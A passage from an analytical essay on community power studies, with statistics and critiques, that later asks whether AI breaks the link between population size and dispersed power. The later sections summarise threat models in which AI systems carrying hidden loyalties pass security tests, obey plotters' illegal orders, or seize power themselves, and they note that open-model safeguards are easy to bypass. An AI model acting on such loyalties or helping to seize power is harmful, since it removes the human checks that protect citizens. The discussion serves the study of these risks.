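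### The findings by feature

The table sets Walton's surveys of case studies beside the two comparisons that did not rely on a mixture of published verdicts.

| Feature | Walton's surveys | Clark, 51 cities | *Community structure and leadership structure*, 39 communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger population | No clear difference | More dispersed | More dispersed |
| Economic diversification | No clear difference | More dispersed, by the usual account | Demographic and ecological features predict poorly in general |
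| Absentee ownership | More competitive | No established result | No established result |
| Party competition | More competitive | No established result | Not tested |
| Reformed government | No established result | More concentrated | More concentrated; best predictor |

The case studies and the later comparisons support correlations with almost entirely different features. Walton found correlations with ownership and parties, but neither Clark's study nor Lyon's can be used to check them. The evidence on city size conflicts, and there are good reasons to prefer Clark's and Lyon's findings. Clark asked the same questions in every city, two samples gave the same result, and Walton's surveys could have missed a modest effect by chance or because they mixed methods.

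The evidence on economic variety is weaker because it rests mainly on Clark's 51 cities, which don't include the small mill towns where dependence on one employer should matter most.

### What 51 and 39 cities can detect

A correlation must reach about .28 to be significant at the 5 percent level in a random sample of 51 cities, and about .32 in a sample of 39. Correlations of these sizes account for roughly 8 and 10 percent of the variation in power scores. The next table shows how often correlations of different strengths would be significant in samples of each size.

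| True correlation | Chance of detecting it with 51 cities | Chance of detecting it with 39 cities |
|---|---|---|
| .20 | 29% | 23% |
| .30 | 57% | 46% |
| .40 | 84% | 72% |

A feature with a true correlation of .30 would therefore fail the test more often than not in a sample of 39. Lyon concludes that demographic features are poor predictors, which is convincing if it means that none of them has a very strong effect, but much less convincing if it means that a particular feature has no effect.

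Small samples also exaggerate the weak correlations they detect. If the true correlation is .20, an estimate from 51 cities will be significant only when chance has pushed it up to .28 or more. Even a fairly strong observed correlation of .40 in 51 cities is compatible with a true one anywhere from about .14 to .61.

Errors in the power scores make a correlation even harder to detect. If 60 percent of the variation in the scores reflects real differences between cities and the rest is random error, a true correlation of .40 will appear as about .31 on average. The chance of detecting it in 39 cities then falls from 72 percent to about half.

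### Why the ranking of features is unstable

Calling reform the best predictor of concentrated power is a stronger claim than calling it a predictor, and it requires comparing features that are related, since older and larger cities tended to have less reformed charters. The following invented figures describe two samples in which large population and an unreformed charter correlate at .60. The last two columns give standardized regression coefficients, which adjust each feature for the other.

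| Sample | Size alone | Unreformed charter alone | Size, adjusted for charter | Charter, adjusted for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | .40 | .45 | .20 | .33 |
| Second | .45 | .40 | .33 | .20 |

Each coefficient is found by subtracting .60 times the other feature's correlation with power from the feature's own correlation, then dividing by 0.64 (1 minus the square of .60). For size in the first sample, that is (.40 − .27) ÷ 0.64, or about .20. Because the two features are so strongly correlated, changing each simple correlation by only .05 reverses their ranking and makes the leading feature look more than 1.5 times as important as the other.

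Chance could easily produce changes of that size. With 39 cities, it typically moves a correlation of this strength by more than .10 in either direction. The correlations for size and charter would have to differ by about .25 for the difference to be significant.

The ranking also depends on how well researchers can measure each feature. They can find a city's exact charter type in a directory. Population figures are accurate too, but population is only a stand-in for the number of organized groups, which is what the argument from size is about. Suppose the number of groups correlates at .60 with dispersed power and at .60 with population, and population has no other connection with power. Population will then correlate with dispersed power at only .36. Charter type, with a true correlation of .40, would rank above population, even though the number of groups is more closely related to power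 than either.

Studying more cities would reduce the role of chance. But if a city's charter correlates with dispersed power at .45 and its population at .40, researchers would need a random sample of about 960 cities to establish that the charter is the better predictor. Only 676 American cities had more than 25,000 people in 1960.

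## Whether a dispersed score means that more people have influence

Clark and Lyon both found that power was more dispersed in larger cities. But their scores describe leaders, and a city can have many leaders while most of its residents have no more say than people elsewhere. The scores may also miss power that its holders don't need to use openly.

### Issues that never come up

Researchers can count decision makers only when there is a decision to study. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that people also use power to confine a community's decisions to "safe" issues. They called this nondecision-making. It occurs when a community's dominant values, customary procedures or balance of power stop a grievance from becoming a public issue. Researchers can trace a council's vote to reject a smoke ordinance, but they have no decision to trace if nobody proposes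 the ordinance because everyone expects it to fail.

Their example came from Vidich and Bensman's study of a rural town called Springdale. School administrators there had serious complaints but kept them to themselves. They knew that rural values prevailed, that few of the town's leaders were professionals, and that the town traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote. A researcher tracing Springdale's decisions would find no dispute over these complaints, and so could not identify a winner.

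Whether such a silence affects a city's score depends on how the researcher chooses issues. Suppose two steel towns each settle three issues, and six different actors take part in each issue. In one town, another six actors fight over smoke control, while in the other nobody mentions smoke. A researcher who follows whatever issues arise, and averages the number of actors per issue, gets six in both towns. A researcher who asks about smoke in both towns counts 24 distinct actors in the first and 18 in the second. Clark's fixed list included air pollution control, so his method could record some silences as low participation. But the lower count does not show whether people in the second town feared the steel company or had cleaner air.

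Bachrach and Baratz also objected to treating participation as power. A farmer who sells 0.001 percent of the wheat supply has some effect on its price, but far less than General Motors has on the price of cars. If researchers credit everyone who takes part in a decision with power, they will find dispersed power wherever they look. Dahl and Clark partly avoided this problem by recording who prevailed. But a simple count of winners gives a group that stopped a large tax increase the same weight as one that got a bus stop moved.

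### Gary and East Chicago

Crenson (1971), in *The un-politics of air pollution*, compared cities to find out why some ignored dirty air. His best-known comparison is between Gary and East Chicago, neighboring steel cities in Indiana. By the usual account, both were badly polluted, but East Chicago adopted an air pollution ordinance in 1949 and Gary did not until 1962. U.S. Steel had founded Gary and dominated its economy, while East Chicago had several large companies. U.S. Steel had mostly stayed out of the debate, so Crenson attributed much of Gary's delay to the company's reputation for power.

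A company can have this effect through other people's expectations. An official who thinks the company would cut jobs if it had to pay for smoke controls doesn't draft an ordinance. Residents who see that no official is interested don't start a clean-air group. With no draft and no group, the newspaper has little to report, and the company never has to state its position.

Gary also had about three times as many residents as East Chicago in 1960. By the argument from size, Gary should have had more groups able to raise the issue. The contrast better fits the argument about dependence on one employer, though the cities could have differed in other ways that affected the timing.

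Crenson also used interviews with leaders in 51 cities, apparently the same sample as Clark's. According to summaries of the book, he found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. This extends the argument beyond two cities, but the direction of cause is uncertain, because informants in a smoky city that has done nothing about its air might conclude from the inaction that industry is powerful.

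Gary does not quite fit Bachrach and Baratz's own definition of power. They required a conflict of interests or values, compliance, and fear of a sanction, and they added that the person threatened must know what is expected. U.S. Steel made no demands, so it had not told anyone what it expected. Gary better fits what they called nondecision-making, which they thought leaders could sustain "indirectly and unconsciously". A researcher can more usefully ask whether Gary would have acted earlier if U.S. Steel had been indifferent to smoke controls. If so, the company affected the outcome whether or not it intended to.

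### Wolfinger's reply

In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, Wolfinger (1971) argued that the idea of nondecisions was of little use for research. He said it rests on unrealistic assumptions about politics and requires data that are difficult or impossible to collect. He also argued that even the obtainable data do not support sensible conclusions about who has power.

Wolfinger had good reason to complain that the concept of a nondecision was vague. Bachrach and Baratz's 1970 book *Power and Poverty* redefined it as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision maker's values or interests. Wolfinger replied that this seemed to cover every time the decision maker wins. The book's examples from Baltimore included both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces. They also included the main business association's support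 for racial integration, because it helped keep middle-class and militant Black residents divided. If opposing a group's aims and supporting them both count as nondecisions, it is hard to see what evidence could show that none had occurred.

People may also stay silent for reasons other than fear. The economist Mancur Olson argued that people may reasonably stay out of collective action because one person's effort is unlikely to benefit that person. Sometimes the supposedly powerful also keep quiet out of fear. Wolfinger cites Delbert Miller's research in Seattle, which used the reputational method to identify a power structure of big businessmen. Most of these men favored a proposed right-to-work law, which would have restricted compulsory union membership, but they were afraid to support it publicly, and it lost.

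Officials' fear of voters can give ordinary residents influence that doesn't appear in a list of participants. Springdale's village board gave way when a measure had enough support, to keep the measure's backers from running a rival slate. In New Haven, Wolfinger spent time with Mayor Lee and his chief aides and saw that Lee worried constantly about the next election, so voters who never attended a meeting may have affected what he proposed.

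Wolfinger's objections are weaker against comparisons like Crenson's than against studies of a single city, where it is very hard to tell whether anyone suppressed a missing issue. Wolfinger himself noted Andrew McFarland's suggestion that comparing places might identify events that failed to happen in one of them. If two cities have equally dirty air and equally worried residents, but only one debates smoke control, the lack of debate in the other needs an explanation. To test the effect of a dominant company, researchers would need air measurements, a survey of residents' concerns, and several cities with and without such a company. They could collect all of this in cities today, but not for Gary in the 1950s.

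Wolfinger was less dismissive after Frey's *Comment* on his article. In his *Rejoinder to Frey's “Comment”*, he credited Frederick Frey with rescuing the idea from the ideological setting in which its advocates had usually discussed it, but reported that they both found Bachrach and Baratz's research procedures unsatisfactory.

### Testing the scores by what cities did

Researchers can also check whether cities with different power scores behave differently. There are reasonable arguments for opposite predictions. One is that cities with concentrated power should get more done because fewer people can block a project. The other is that cities with dispersed power should get more done because more groups are active and can start one.

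Aiken compared his scores for 31 communities with their participation in public housing, urban renewal, the war on poverty and Model Cities, a federal program for improving poor neighborhoods. Participation was greater where power was more dispersed. But the correlations for three of the programs, from .16 to .43, are imprecise because the sample is so small. If the 31 communities were a random sample, an observed correlation of .43 would be compatible with a true one from about .09 to .68. For .16, the range would be about −.21 to .49, so there might be no relationship.

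Clark's study of 51 cities supports the same conclusion. Aiken and Alford report that he found that cities with more dispersed power spent more, both in general and on urban renewal, although he had predicted the opposite.

Amos Hawley's 1963 study appeared to contradict these results. Hartling (1974), in *Structural Correlates of Community Innovation*, explains that Hawley defined power as the ability to mobilize a community's people and resources. Hawley thought that managers exercised this power, so he treated a low share of managers as a sign that it was concentrated. He counted cities as most successful in urban renewal if they had completed a program or were still in one, less successful if they had withdrawn, and least successful if they had never entered one. Cities with a lower share of managers tended to be more successful, so he concluded that concentrated power helps a community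 act.

His conclusion depends on whether the share of managers measures concentrated power. The census records people's occupations where they live, so a suburb full of executives would score as dispersed even if they all managed firms in another city. Hartling describes a different objection by Bruce Straits. Many studies had found that the concentration of power depends on city size. If they were right, a good measure of concentration should also vary with size, but Hawley found that his measure was largely independent of it.

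*The Ecological Approach in Measuring Community Power Concentration* (1973) tested Hawley's measure, the share of managers, on three groups of communities whose power structures other researchers had already studied. The share was higher where power was concentrated, the reverse of what Hawley had assumed. But the paper concluded that the measure was invalid because it accounted for so little of the variation in power. Hawley's data are therefore weak evidence that either concentrated or dispersed power helps cities act. The test itself relied on a mixture of reputational and decisional studies.

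Aiken and Alford accepted Hawley's figures but not his interpretation. The cities with few managers tended to be older manufacturing cities with large plants and mayor-council governments, many of them in the Northeast. Since their theory predicts many centers of power in such cities, they read the same correlation as evidence that having many organized groups makes it easier for a city to act.

### Poverty funds in 676 cities

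Aiken and Alford's own test used much more data. They recorded how much each city had obtained per resident from the federal Office of Economic Opportunity by June 30, 1966, nearly two years into the war on poverty. Amounts ranged from nothing to $48.02 and averaged $3.62. They left out the Job Corps because federal officials had largely organized it. The other programs required some local initiative but usually did not need the city government's active agreement, so a YMCA or a group of mothers could apply.

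Older and larger cities obtained more money per resident. The table shows how the relationships with age and size changed as Aiken and Alford adjusted for other features. The first three rows give correlations, and the last gives standardized regression coefficients. Positive figures mean that older or larger cities obtained more.

| Adjustment | Older city | Larger city |
|---|---|---|
| None | .48 | .37 |
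| For the other of the two features | .35 | .16 |
| For six measures of need, such as income and unemployment | .42 | .34 |
| For each other and thirteen further features | .24 | .12 |

The thirteen features covered need, racial and ethnic makeup, the number of city employees and the city's charter. Together they accounted for 33.3 percent of the variation in poverty money, and adding size and age raised this to 38.0 percent. Based on the published test statistics, size by itself added about 0.8 percentage points and age about 2.0. The remaining 1.9 or so points of the increase cannot be attributed to one or the other. Both remained statistically significant, but even a weak relationship can be significant in a sample of 676.

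These small figures may understate the effect of size. If a large population produces varied groups, and those groups win more grants, adjusting for racial and ethnic makeup removes part of that effect. Aiken and Alford said they could not divide up the variation that several features explained jointly.

Aiken and Alford measured money as the logarithm of the amount in cents, after adding one cent so that cities with nothing could be included. On that scale, the step from nothing to $1 is larger than the step from $1 to $48.02. The results therefore depend heavily on whether a city obtained any money, although they found broadly similar patterns when they used the number of programs instead.

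They attributed the remaining effects of city size and age to centers of power and their past dealings with one another. But they thought that many groups had probably applied for anti-poverty money without knowing what others were doing. Past dealings would not have helped those groups much, yet age, the stand-in for such dealings, was the stronger predictor. Older cities may simply have had more charities and public agencies experienced in applying for grants.

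Hartling's results are another reason for caution about treating grants as a sign of one general capacity to act. She compared cities that applied to the Model Cities program with cities of similar size that did not. In cities of 25,000 to 49,999 people, but in no other size group, applying was related to poverty and to the variety of occupations and of racial and ethnic groups. In cities of 50,000 to 99,999, almost none of the features she tested were related to applying. She also distinguished applying for money, receiving it and using it successfully. The total dollars a city received reflects the first two but not whether it used the money successfully.

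### Participation, capacity and ordinary residents

Aiken and Alford thought researchers had paid too much attention to whether one group makes most decisions, and too little to what a city can accomplish. Answering either question doesn't show how much influence ordinary residents have.

| Study | Measure of power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, 51 cities | Number of actors on each issue and their overlap | City spending |
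| Aiken, 31 communities | Type of power structure, coded from case studies | Participation in federal programs |
| Hawley | Share of managers, proprietors and officials | Progress in urban renewal |
| Aiken and Alford, 676 cities | None; size and age as stand-ins for organized groups and their relationships | Poverty money per resident |

Clark's scores mainly measure how many leaders take part and how far they specialize. The measure used for the largest sample covers only one kind of ability to get things done, winning money from outside. None of the four measures how much influence ordinary residents have.

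New Haven shows why a city's capacity to act can differ from how widely people participate in its decisions. Dahl had made the city famous for dispersed power, but Mayor Lee ran its urban renewal program from the center of his own coalition. Wolfinger cites 1966 figures that put the program at $790.25 per resident, against an average of $53.51 for all cities. Lee's ability to coordinate the other participants may have contributed more to this result than the number of people involved.

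Capacity is also a poor guide to residents' influence. Urban renewal often meant demolishing housing. A city that cleared a neighborhood over its residents' objections would count as a success in Hawley's data, just like one whose residents had asked for the project. Poverty programs were more likely to bring poor residents into contact with officials, but having a program did not mean that residents knew how to use it. Aiken and Alford quote the chairman of a neighborhood committee in Topeka, Kansas, who said "we just don't know the techniques" for using local government and community services.

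Aiken and Alford's closest measure of ordinary residents' involvement was turnout in local elections. Poverty funding had a correlation of .14 with the share of adults who voted and .20 with the share of registered voters who did, which correspond to about 2 and 4 percent of the variation. Turnout doesn't measure whether the results changed what the city did. Even when voters decide an issue directly, the majority can use its influence against a minority, as in Wolfinger's example of the California referendum that repealed the state's fair-housing law.

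To measure residents' influence, researchers would have to compare what residents wanted with what the city did. They would have to concentrate on issues where residents disagreed with organized leaders, because when the two agree, either could be responsible for a popular policy. They would also have to include problems that residents named in a survey but the council never discussed, since council records alone would leave out cases like Gary's smoke. If residents got their way more often in cities with dispersed scores, even when leaders opposed them, that would be good evidence that the scores reflect the influence of people beyond the leaders whom researchers counted.

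## Whether AI breaks the link between size and dispersed power

Large cities have more organized groups than small ones, and those groups and the city government have all needed people to do their work. An AI-run institution could grow without hiring anyone. A tax office, for example, might process ten times as many returns with a tenth of the staff. Several writers argue that power has stayed dispersed partly because leaders of large institutions depend on many people who can refuse an order, leak it, strike or leave, and that growth without hiring would remove this dependence.

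The argument about cities concerned how many independent groups a population can support, while this one concerns how many people each institution needs. AI could raise the first number and lower the second. If AI did the work of a hired organizer, the tenants' association that needed 200 paying members might manage with 20, so a town of 10,000 people could support one. But the landlord might also no longer need employees who could refuse to carry out an eviction.

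### Why the number of helpers matters

Suppose a mayor wants to falsify an election count, and each person who has to help has a 1 percent chance of refusing or telling a newspaper. The table gives the chance that nobody refuses or talks. Where helpers act in units, the 1 percent chance applies to each unit as a whole.

| Helpers the plan requires | How they decide | Chance that nobody refuses or leaks |
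|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Each person separately | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | In ten units that always act together | 90% |
| 100 | Each person separately | 37% |
| 10 | Each person separately | 90% |

A large staff is a safeguard only if its members decide independently. Replacing 990 of the 1,000 helpers with obedient machines makes the plan far safer for the mayor, but so does organizing the 1,000 into ten units that follow their commanders.

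AI would weaken some forms of resistance sooner than others. A strike needs many workers, and it loses force once AI can do enough of their work to keep the institution open. Refusing an order or quitting also has little effect if AI can do the work instead. A leak, however, takes only one person who can read the records. An institution could therefore withstand almost any strike while still employing dozens of people who could expose it.

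### Seizing power without human support

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. Until now, a coup has needed soldiers who will follow illegal orders and officials who will keep the government running afterward.

They describe three ways around this. A political or military leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people install in good faith, such as military robots that pass every security test. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to an AI far better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuading people or hacking.

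The argument holds only if AI can replace or overpower the people whose support a coup requires, including by using force. It also holds only if the AI obeys the plotters' illegal orders and nobody with comparable AI can stop them in time. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Relying on AI is also risky for the plotters. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup attempt of this kind would make it very easy for misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims of its own, to seize power instead. The plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. A cautious ruler therefore has a reason to keep human staff, but that reason weakens as rulers come to trust their systems, whether or not that trust is justified.

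### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that could happen without anyone plotting it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. The concern is that people in general lose influence, whoever or whatever gains it.

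Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep institutions serving human interests both by deliberate action, such as voting, boycotts and strikes, and by being necessary to those institutions. A state that needs skilled taxpayers has a reason to educate them, and one that recruits soldiers from the population can't harm that population too much. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook, they say, because nobody has seen a society that didn't need people.

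Their conclusion depends on several premises:

- Institutions serve people largely because they depend on them, and not only because of law or custom.
- AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role.
- Competition punishes institutions that keep people in those roles.
- Governments, markets and culture do not make up for the influence that people lose.

The first premise is hard to test, because people who are necessary to the state often have votes as well. Retired people are a partial exception. They supply little labor and can't strike, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, which suggests that votes alone give people some power. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that votes would become less secure too, because a state that gets little from its citizens loses little by taking away their rights.

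The pressure to remove people should be weaker in many public bodies, such as courts, than in companies or armies, because they face less competition. A company that requires human approval for every purchase may lose business to a faster rival, and an army that waits for human decisions may lose a battle. A county court doesn't lose its cases to a faster court in the next county. Government budget cuts could still force such bodies to remove people.

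Kulveit and colleagues also argue that protecting people in one area can leave them more vulnerable in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed. But they would then rely on the state for income, while the state would no longer need their taxes.

### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a related argument about states and companies that earn their money from AI. They say powerful organizations look after ordinary people both because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten a leader's hold on power through votes or revolt. AI that replaces labor would directly remove the first reason, but the second could survive, so the argument also requires elections and revolts to lose much of their force.

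Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens' work. These states vary widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

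Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in countries like Oman to a credible threat of revolt. On that account, a ruler's source of income matters less than whether the ruler can safely ignore the population. Drago and Laine accept the explanation but doubt that the threat of revolt will help people under future autocrats, who could use AI to detect opposition early and cheap autonomous drones to defeat an uprising.

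Norway avoided the problem in another way. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it discovered oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that relatively democratic ones did not. This is encouraging for existing democracies, but oil replaced only part of Norway's tax revenue, and the state still needed soldiers, judges and tax inspectors. Oil states are therefore evidence about governments that need fewer taxpayers, but not about governments that also need fewer officials and troops.

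Drago and Laine expect several competing companies and states to control advanced AI. A researcher using the methods of the city studies might well score that as dispersed power, even if most people had no influence over any of them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. The two trends could conflict. If workers lost their wages faster than governments replaced the income, many companies would lose customers and have less to spend on AI. Drago and Laine think the economy could eventually do without those customers, because companies, states and very rich people would keep buying land, energy and computing power from one another.

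### Slow adoption and existing checks

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people and institutions stayed in control. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that might take over. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both of these from diffusion, in which organizations adopt the products and change how they work. Factory owners, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to reorganize their buildings and workforce.

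Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what AI can technically do in medicine, law and other fields where mistakes can do serious harm, because institutions and regulators limit its speed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan adds that there is a big gap between models and products, and that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. For example, an AI that passes a law exam may still be unable to run a law office.

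Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. If so, people could remain necessary even after AI does most of the routine work. The law can also keep people necessary. If a valid arrest warrant requires a judge's signature, the police need the judge's consent even if AI wrote the whole application. They need it even if a machine could do the judge's work better, as long as courts and officials continue to enforce the rule.

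The forum essay *AI is not normal technology* replies that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Drago and Laine themselves list regulation, union pressure and skeptical managers among the things that could slow automation. But they think competition will overcome much of this resistance. They expect automation to start with entry-level office jobs and move up through each company until only the top executives remain, and in some firms to replace the executives too.

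Slow adoption gives legislatures time to protect the positions from which people can refuse orders, but it doesn't protect those positions by itself, and a check can weaken without anyone abolishing it. Suppose a welfare office gradually replaces 500 caseworkers with AI and 20 human supervisors, while the law still requires human approval of every decision. If each employee independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing an illegal policy, the chance that nobody does rises from under 1 percent to 82 percent. To make exposure as likely as before, the supervisors would have to be much more willing to object than the caseworkers were, or have much better protection when they do.

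### Rival suppliers and open models

Power may also stay dispersed because many organizations can obtain capable AI. A leader is less likely to dominate if courts, opposition parties, unions and other governments have systems nearly as good as the leader's. Having several suppliers also makes it harder for any one AI company to dictate terms to the institutions that use its models.

The business market has several suppliers, but only a few are large. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed companies for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* and estimated that Anthropic had 32 percent of business use, OpenAI 25 percent and Google 20 percent, or 77 percent combined. OpenAI's share was about 50 percent at the end of 2023, so a market leader can lose its position quickly.

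Only 11 percent of the companies had changed supplier in the previous year, a rate of about one change per company every nine years. Switching could be difficult, or customers could be satisfied. The figure may also miss companies that use two suppliers and move work between them without dropping either. The survey also doesn't measure how much police forces, courts or armies depend on their suppliers, which matters more for a coup.

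Competition between developers is close. In a May 2026 comparison by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155.1 and 159.4 on an index that combines many tests. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers.

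Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on the kind of task.

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

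In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public analysis of the gap in cyber performance between open-weight and frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months. Epoch AI's figure for the general lag rose from three months to four, but that is little evidence of a trend.

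The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. It suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate for May 2026, the gap would be closer to eight months. The analysis also notes that the gap could be overstated, because outside companies that host open models may run them in ways that reduce their performance.

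Whether a lag of four or even eight months matters depends on how fast someone can use the advantage. A four-month lead could be decisive in a coup that takes a week, but in a dispute that lasts years, such as a fight between a government and a union, both sides would soon have similar tools. AISI points out that the gap also gives people who defend computer networks time to prepare before dangerous capabilities become available without safeguards. A longer gap would help them, but it would also give the leading developers sole access to the best systems for longer.

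Groups with access to the same AI model can have very different amounts of computing power to run it. Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best AI within a year. An opposition party can therefore have a capable assistant, but a government with large data centers could run a hundred thousand copies of the same model, each monitoring a different neighborhood.

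Open models also remove one group of people who could refuse to help with a coup, those who work at the company supplying the model. A company that controls access to its model can cut off a customer that uses it to plan a coup, and its employees can object if it doesn't. Nobody can withdraw a model that the plotters have already downloaded. The Decoder reports that the safeguards on open models are easy to bypass, because no one controls access. Rival closed suppliers therefore offer a protection against plotters that open models lack, although open models protect better against domination by the suppliers.

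A historical parallel from Drago and Laine helps explain why cheap AI might not spread power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron made it possible to arm large parts of the population, and power became more dispersed. Open models are cheap, as iron was, but an army of AI systems running on one would have none of the thousands of soldiers who were needed to carry iron weapons and who could refuse to march.

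### Who could still say no

Slow adoption can keep power dispersed only if the people who remain in an institution can stop it from acting, and rival models can do so only if they answer to different people and can resist one another. The disagreement is therefore about whether institutions will still need the consent of many independent people.

Whether power is dispersed depends on more than the number of staff. Twenty supervisors who rely on summaries from the same AI may all miss an illegal order if the summaries leave it out. Supervisors whom one official can dismiss at will may all approve the order even if they know it is illegal. Five judges with secure jobs, separate staff and direct access to the records could be a stronger check than either group.

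Drago and Laine propose watching where states get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average revenue of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine say the intelligence curse is taking hold when other states' revenues start to look like those of resource-rich countries. But citizens of Norway, one of their examples, have kept their influence. A shift toward taxes on AI companies would show that a state depends less on its workers, but not that they have lost their influence over it.

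Better evidence would come from conflicts in institutions that have already automated much of their work. Kulveit and colleagues, as well as Drago and Laine, should worry less if strikes and elections there still force leaders to change course, especially when doing so costs them money. Narayanan and Kapoor should be less confident if courts, police forces and armies adopt AI within a few years instead of decades, or if governments drop requirements for human approval because they slow AI systems down.

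Judging the danger of a coup requires different evidence, because one successful attempt could be enough and failed plans may stay secret. The danger would look smaller if reliable tests showed that military and government AI refuses illegal orders, even from the head of the organization that runs it. It would look larger if one developer's lead grew from months to years, or if a government came to depend on a single AI supplier for both its army and its police.

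## Features of AI-run institutions that could predict concentrated control

Each of the five features that researchers tested in cities suggests a hypothesis about AI-run institutions. All five hypotheses are untested, and the evidence from cities supports some better than others. In the table, the "operator" is the organization that runs an institution's AI systems and gives them instructions.

| City feature | Counterpart in an AI-run institution | Possible measure | Hypothesis: control is more concentrated where |
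|---|---|---|---|
| Population | People whose consent the institution needs | Smallest group that could carry out a major decision | that group is smaller |
| Economic diversification | Independent AI suppliers and funders | Number of each, adjusted for their shares | there are fewer of them |
| Absentee ownership | Outside rights over the model, data and updates | Number of these rights that outsiders hold | outsiders hold more of them |
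| Party competition | Rivals able to replace the operator | Time a rival needs to take over in a trial | no rival could take over quickly |
| Reformed government | Unelected expert management instead of seats for affected groups | Three-point index | the index is higher |

### Why each hypothesis might hold or fail

Population mattered in cities because it was a proxy for the number of organized groups that could oppose one another. The size of an AI-run institution is not a good proxy for this, because an office can quickly start a thousand more copies of its AI without giving anyone new a say, and it can employ hundreds of people whose help it doesn't need. The first hypothesis concerns only the people whose consent is necessary. Researchers would count them by tracing the steps in several major decisions, such as ending a benefit, and finding the smallest group of people who could complete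 every step. If that takes a policy director, a lawyer and a payments manager, the count is three, though it is closer to one if the director can replace the other two the same day.

This hypothesis would be wrong if people who could refuse never do. With the agreement of an institution's auditors, researchers could send a few unlawful test orders and see how many people stop them. *AI-Enabled Coups* and *Gradual Disempowerment* both argue that the number of people whose cooperation is needed matters, but neither counts them across a set of institutions.

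A supplier or funder can set terms for an institution that can't do without it, which is the reason to diversify. If four interchangeable suppliers each do a quarter of the work, any one that threatens to leave can take away only a quarter of the institution's capacity. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's advice to buy from several independent suppliers rests on similar reasoning, and Drago and Laine already propose tracking where states get their money. But suppliers often do different jobs. A court might rent computing power from one company, a model from another and case-management software from a third, and any of the three could bring it to a halt. Only suppliers that could take over one another's work should count as alternatives, and two products built on the same model should count as one.

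Absentee ownership is the hardest feature to apply to AI-run institutions, because Walton and Goldstein disagreed about whether it concentrates or disperses power. The hypothesis in the table goes against Walton, who expected outside ties to help local challengers. A company that supplies the model for a welfare office brings in no challengers, and an update to the model can affect every case the office handles. Researchers could give an institution one point for each of four rights that an outsider holds: keeping the trained model, keeping the data, installing updates without permission and cutting off the service. A supplier's market share, which surveys such as Menlo Ventures' report, doesn't show which of these rights it has.

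Walton could still be right. A supplier that refuses to process unlawful orders limits what the head of the institution can do, much as a national union could limit a local mill owner. Researchers would also have to count the supplier as a possible controller. Otherwise, a welfare office whose supplier makes the important choices would seem to have no dominant controller.

An operator that could lose its position has a reason to listen to the people who can replace it. Past changes of operator are a poor measure of that pressure, because an institution may have kept the same operator either because it performs well or because switching is too difficult. A trial handover would be more informative. Researchers would give a rival copies of the institution's data and instructions, then time how long it needed to process a normal week's cases correctly. Competition might still leave control concentrated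 if the same minister appoints every operator, because the operators would compete to please that minister.

The last hypothesis has the best support from the city studies, since Clark and Lyon both found more concentrated power under reformed government. It could be tested with an index modeled on Lineberry and Fowler's, which would give an institution one point each if its head is an appointed expert, if the people it affects choose none of its board members, and if the board can't change the AI's instructions without the head's agreement. But seats for affected groups may achieve little. Two tenants on a nine-member housing board can lose every vote, and without technical staff they may not understand what a proposed instruction would do. Warshaw's findings on ward elections raise the same doubt.

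### The effective number of controllers

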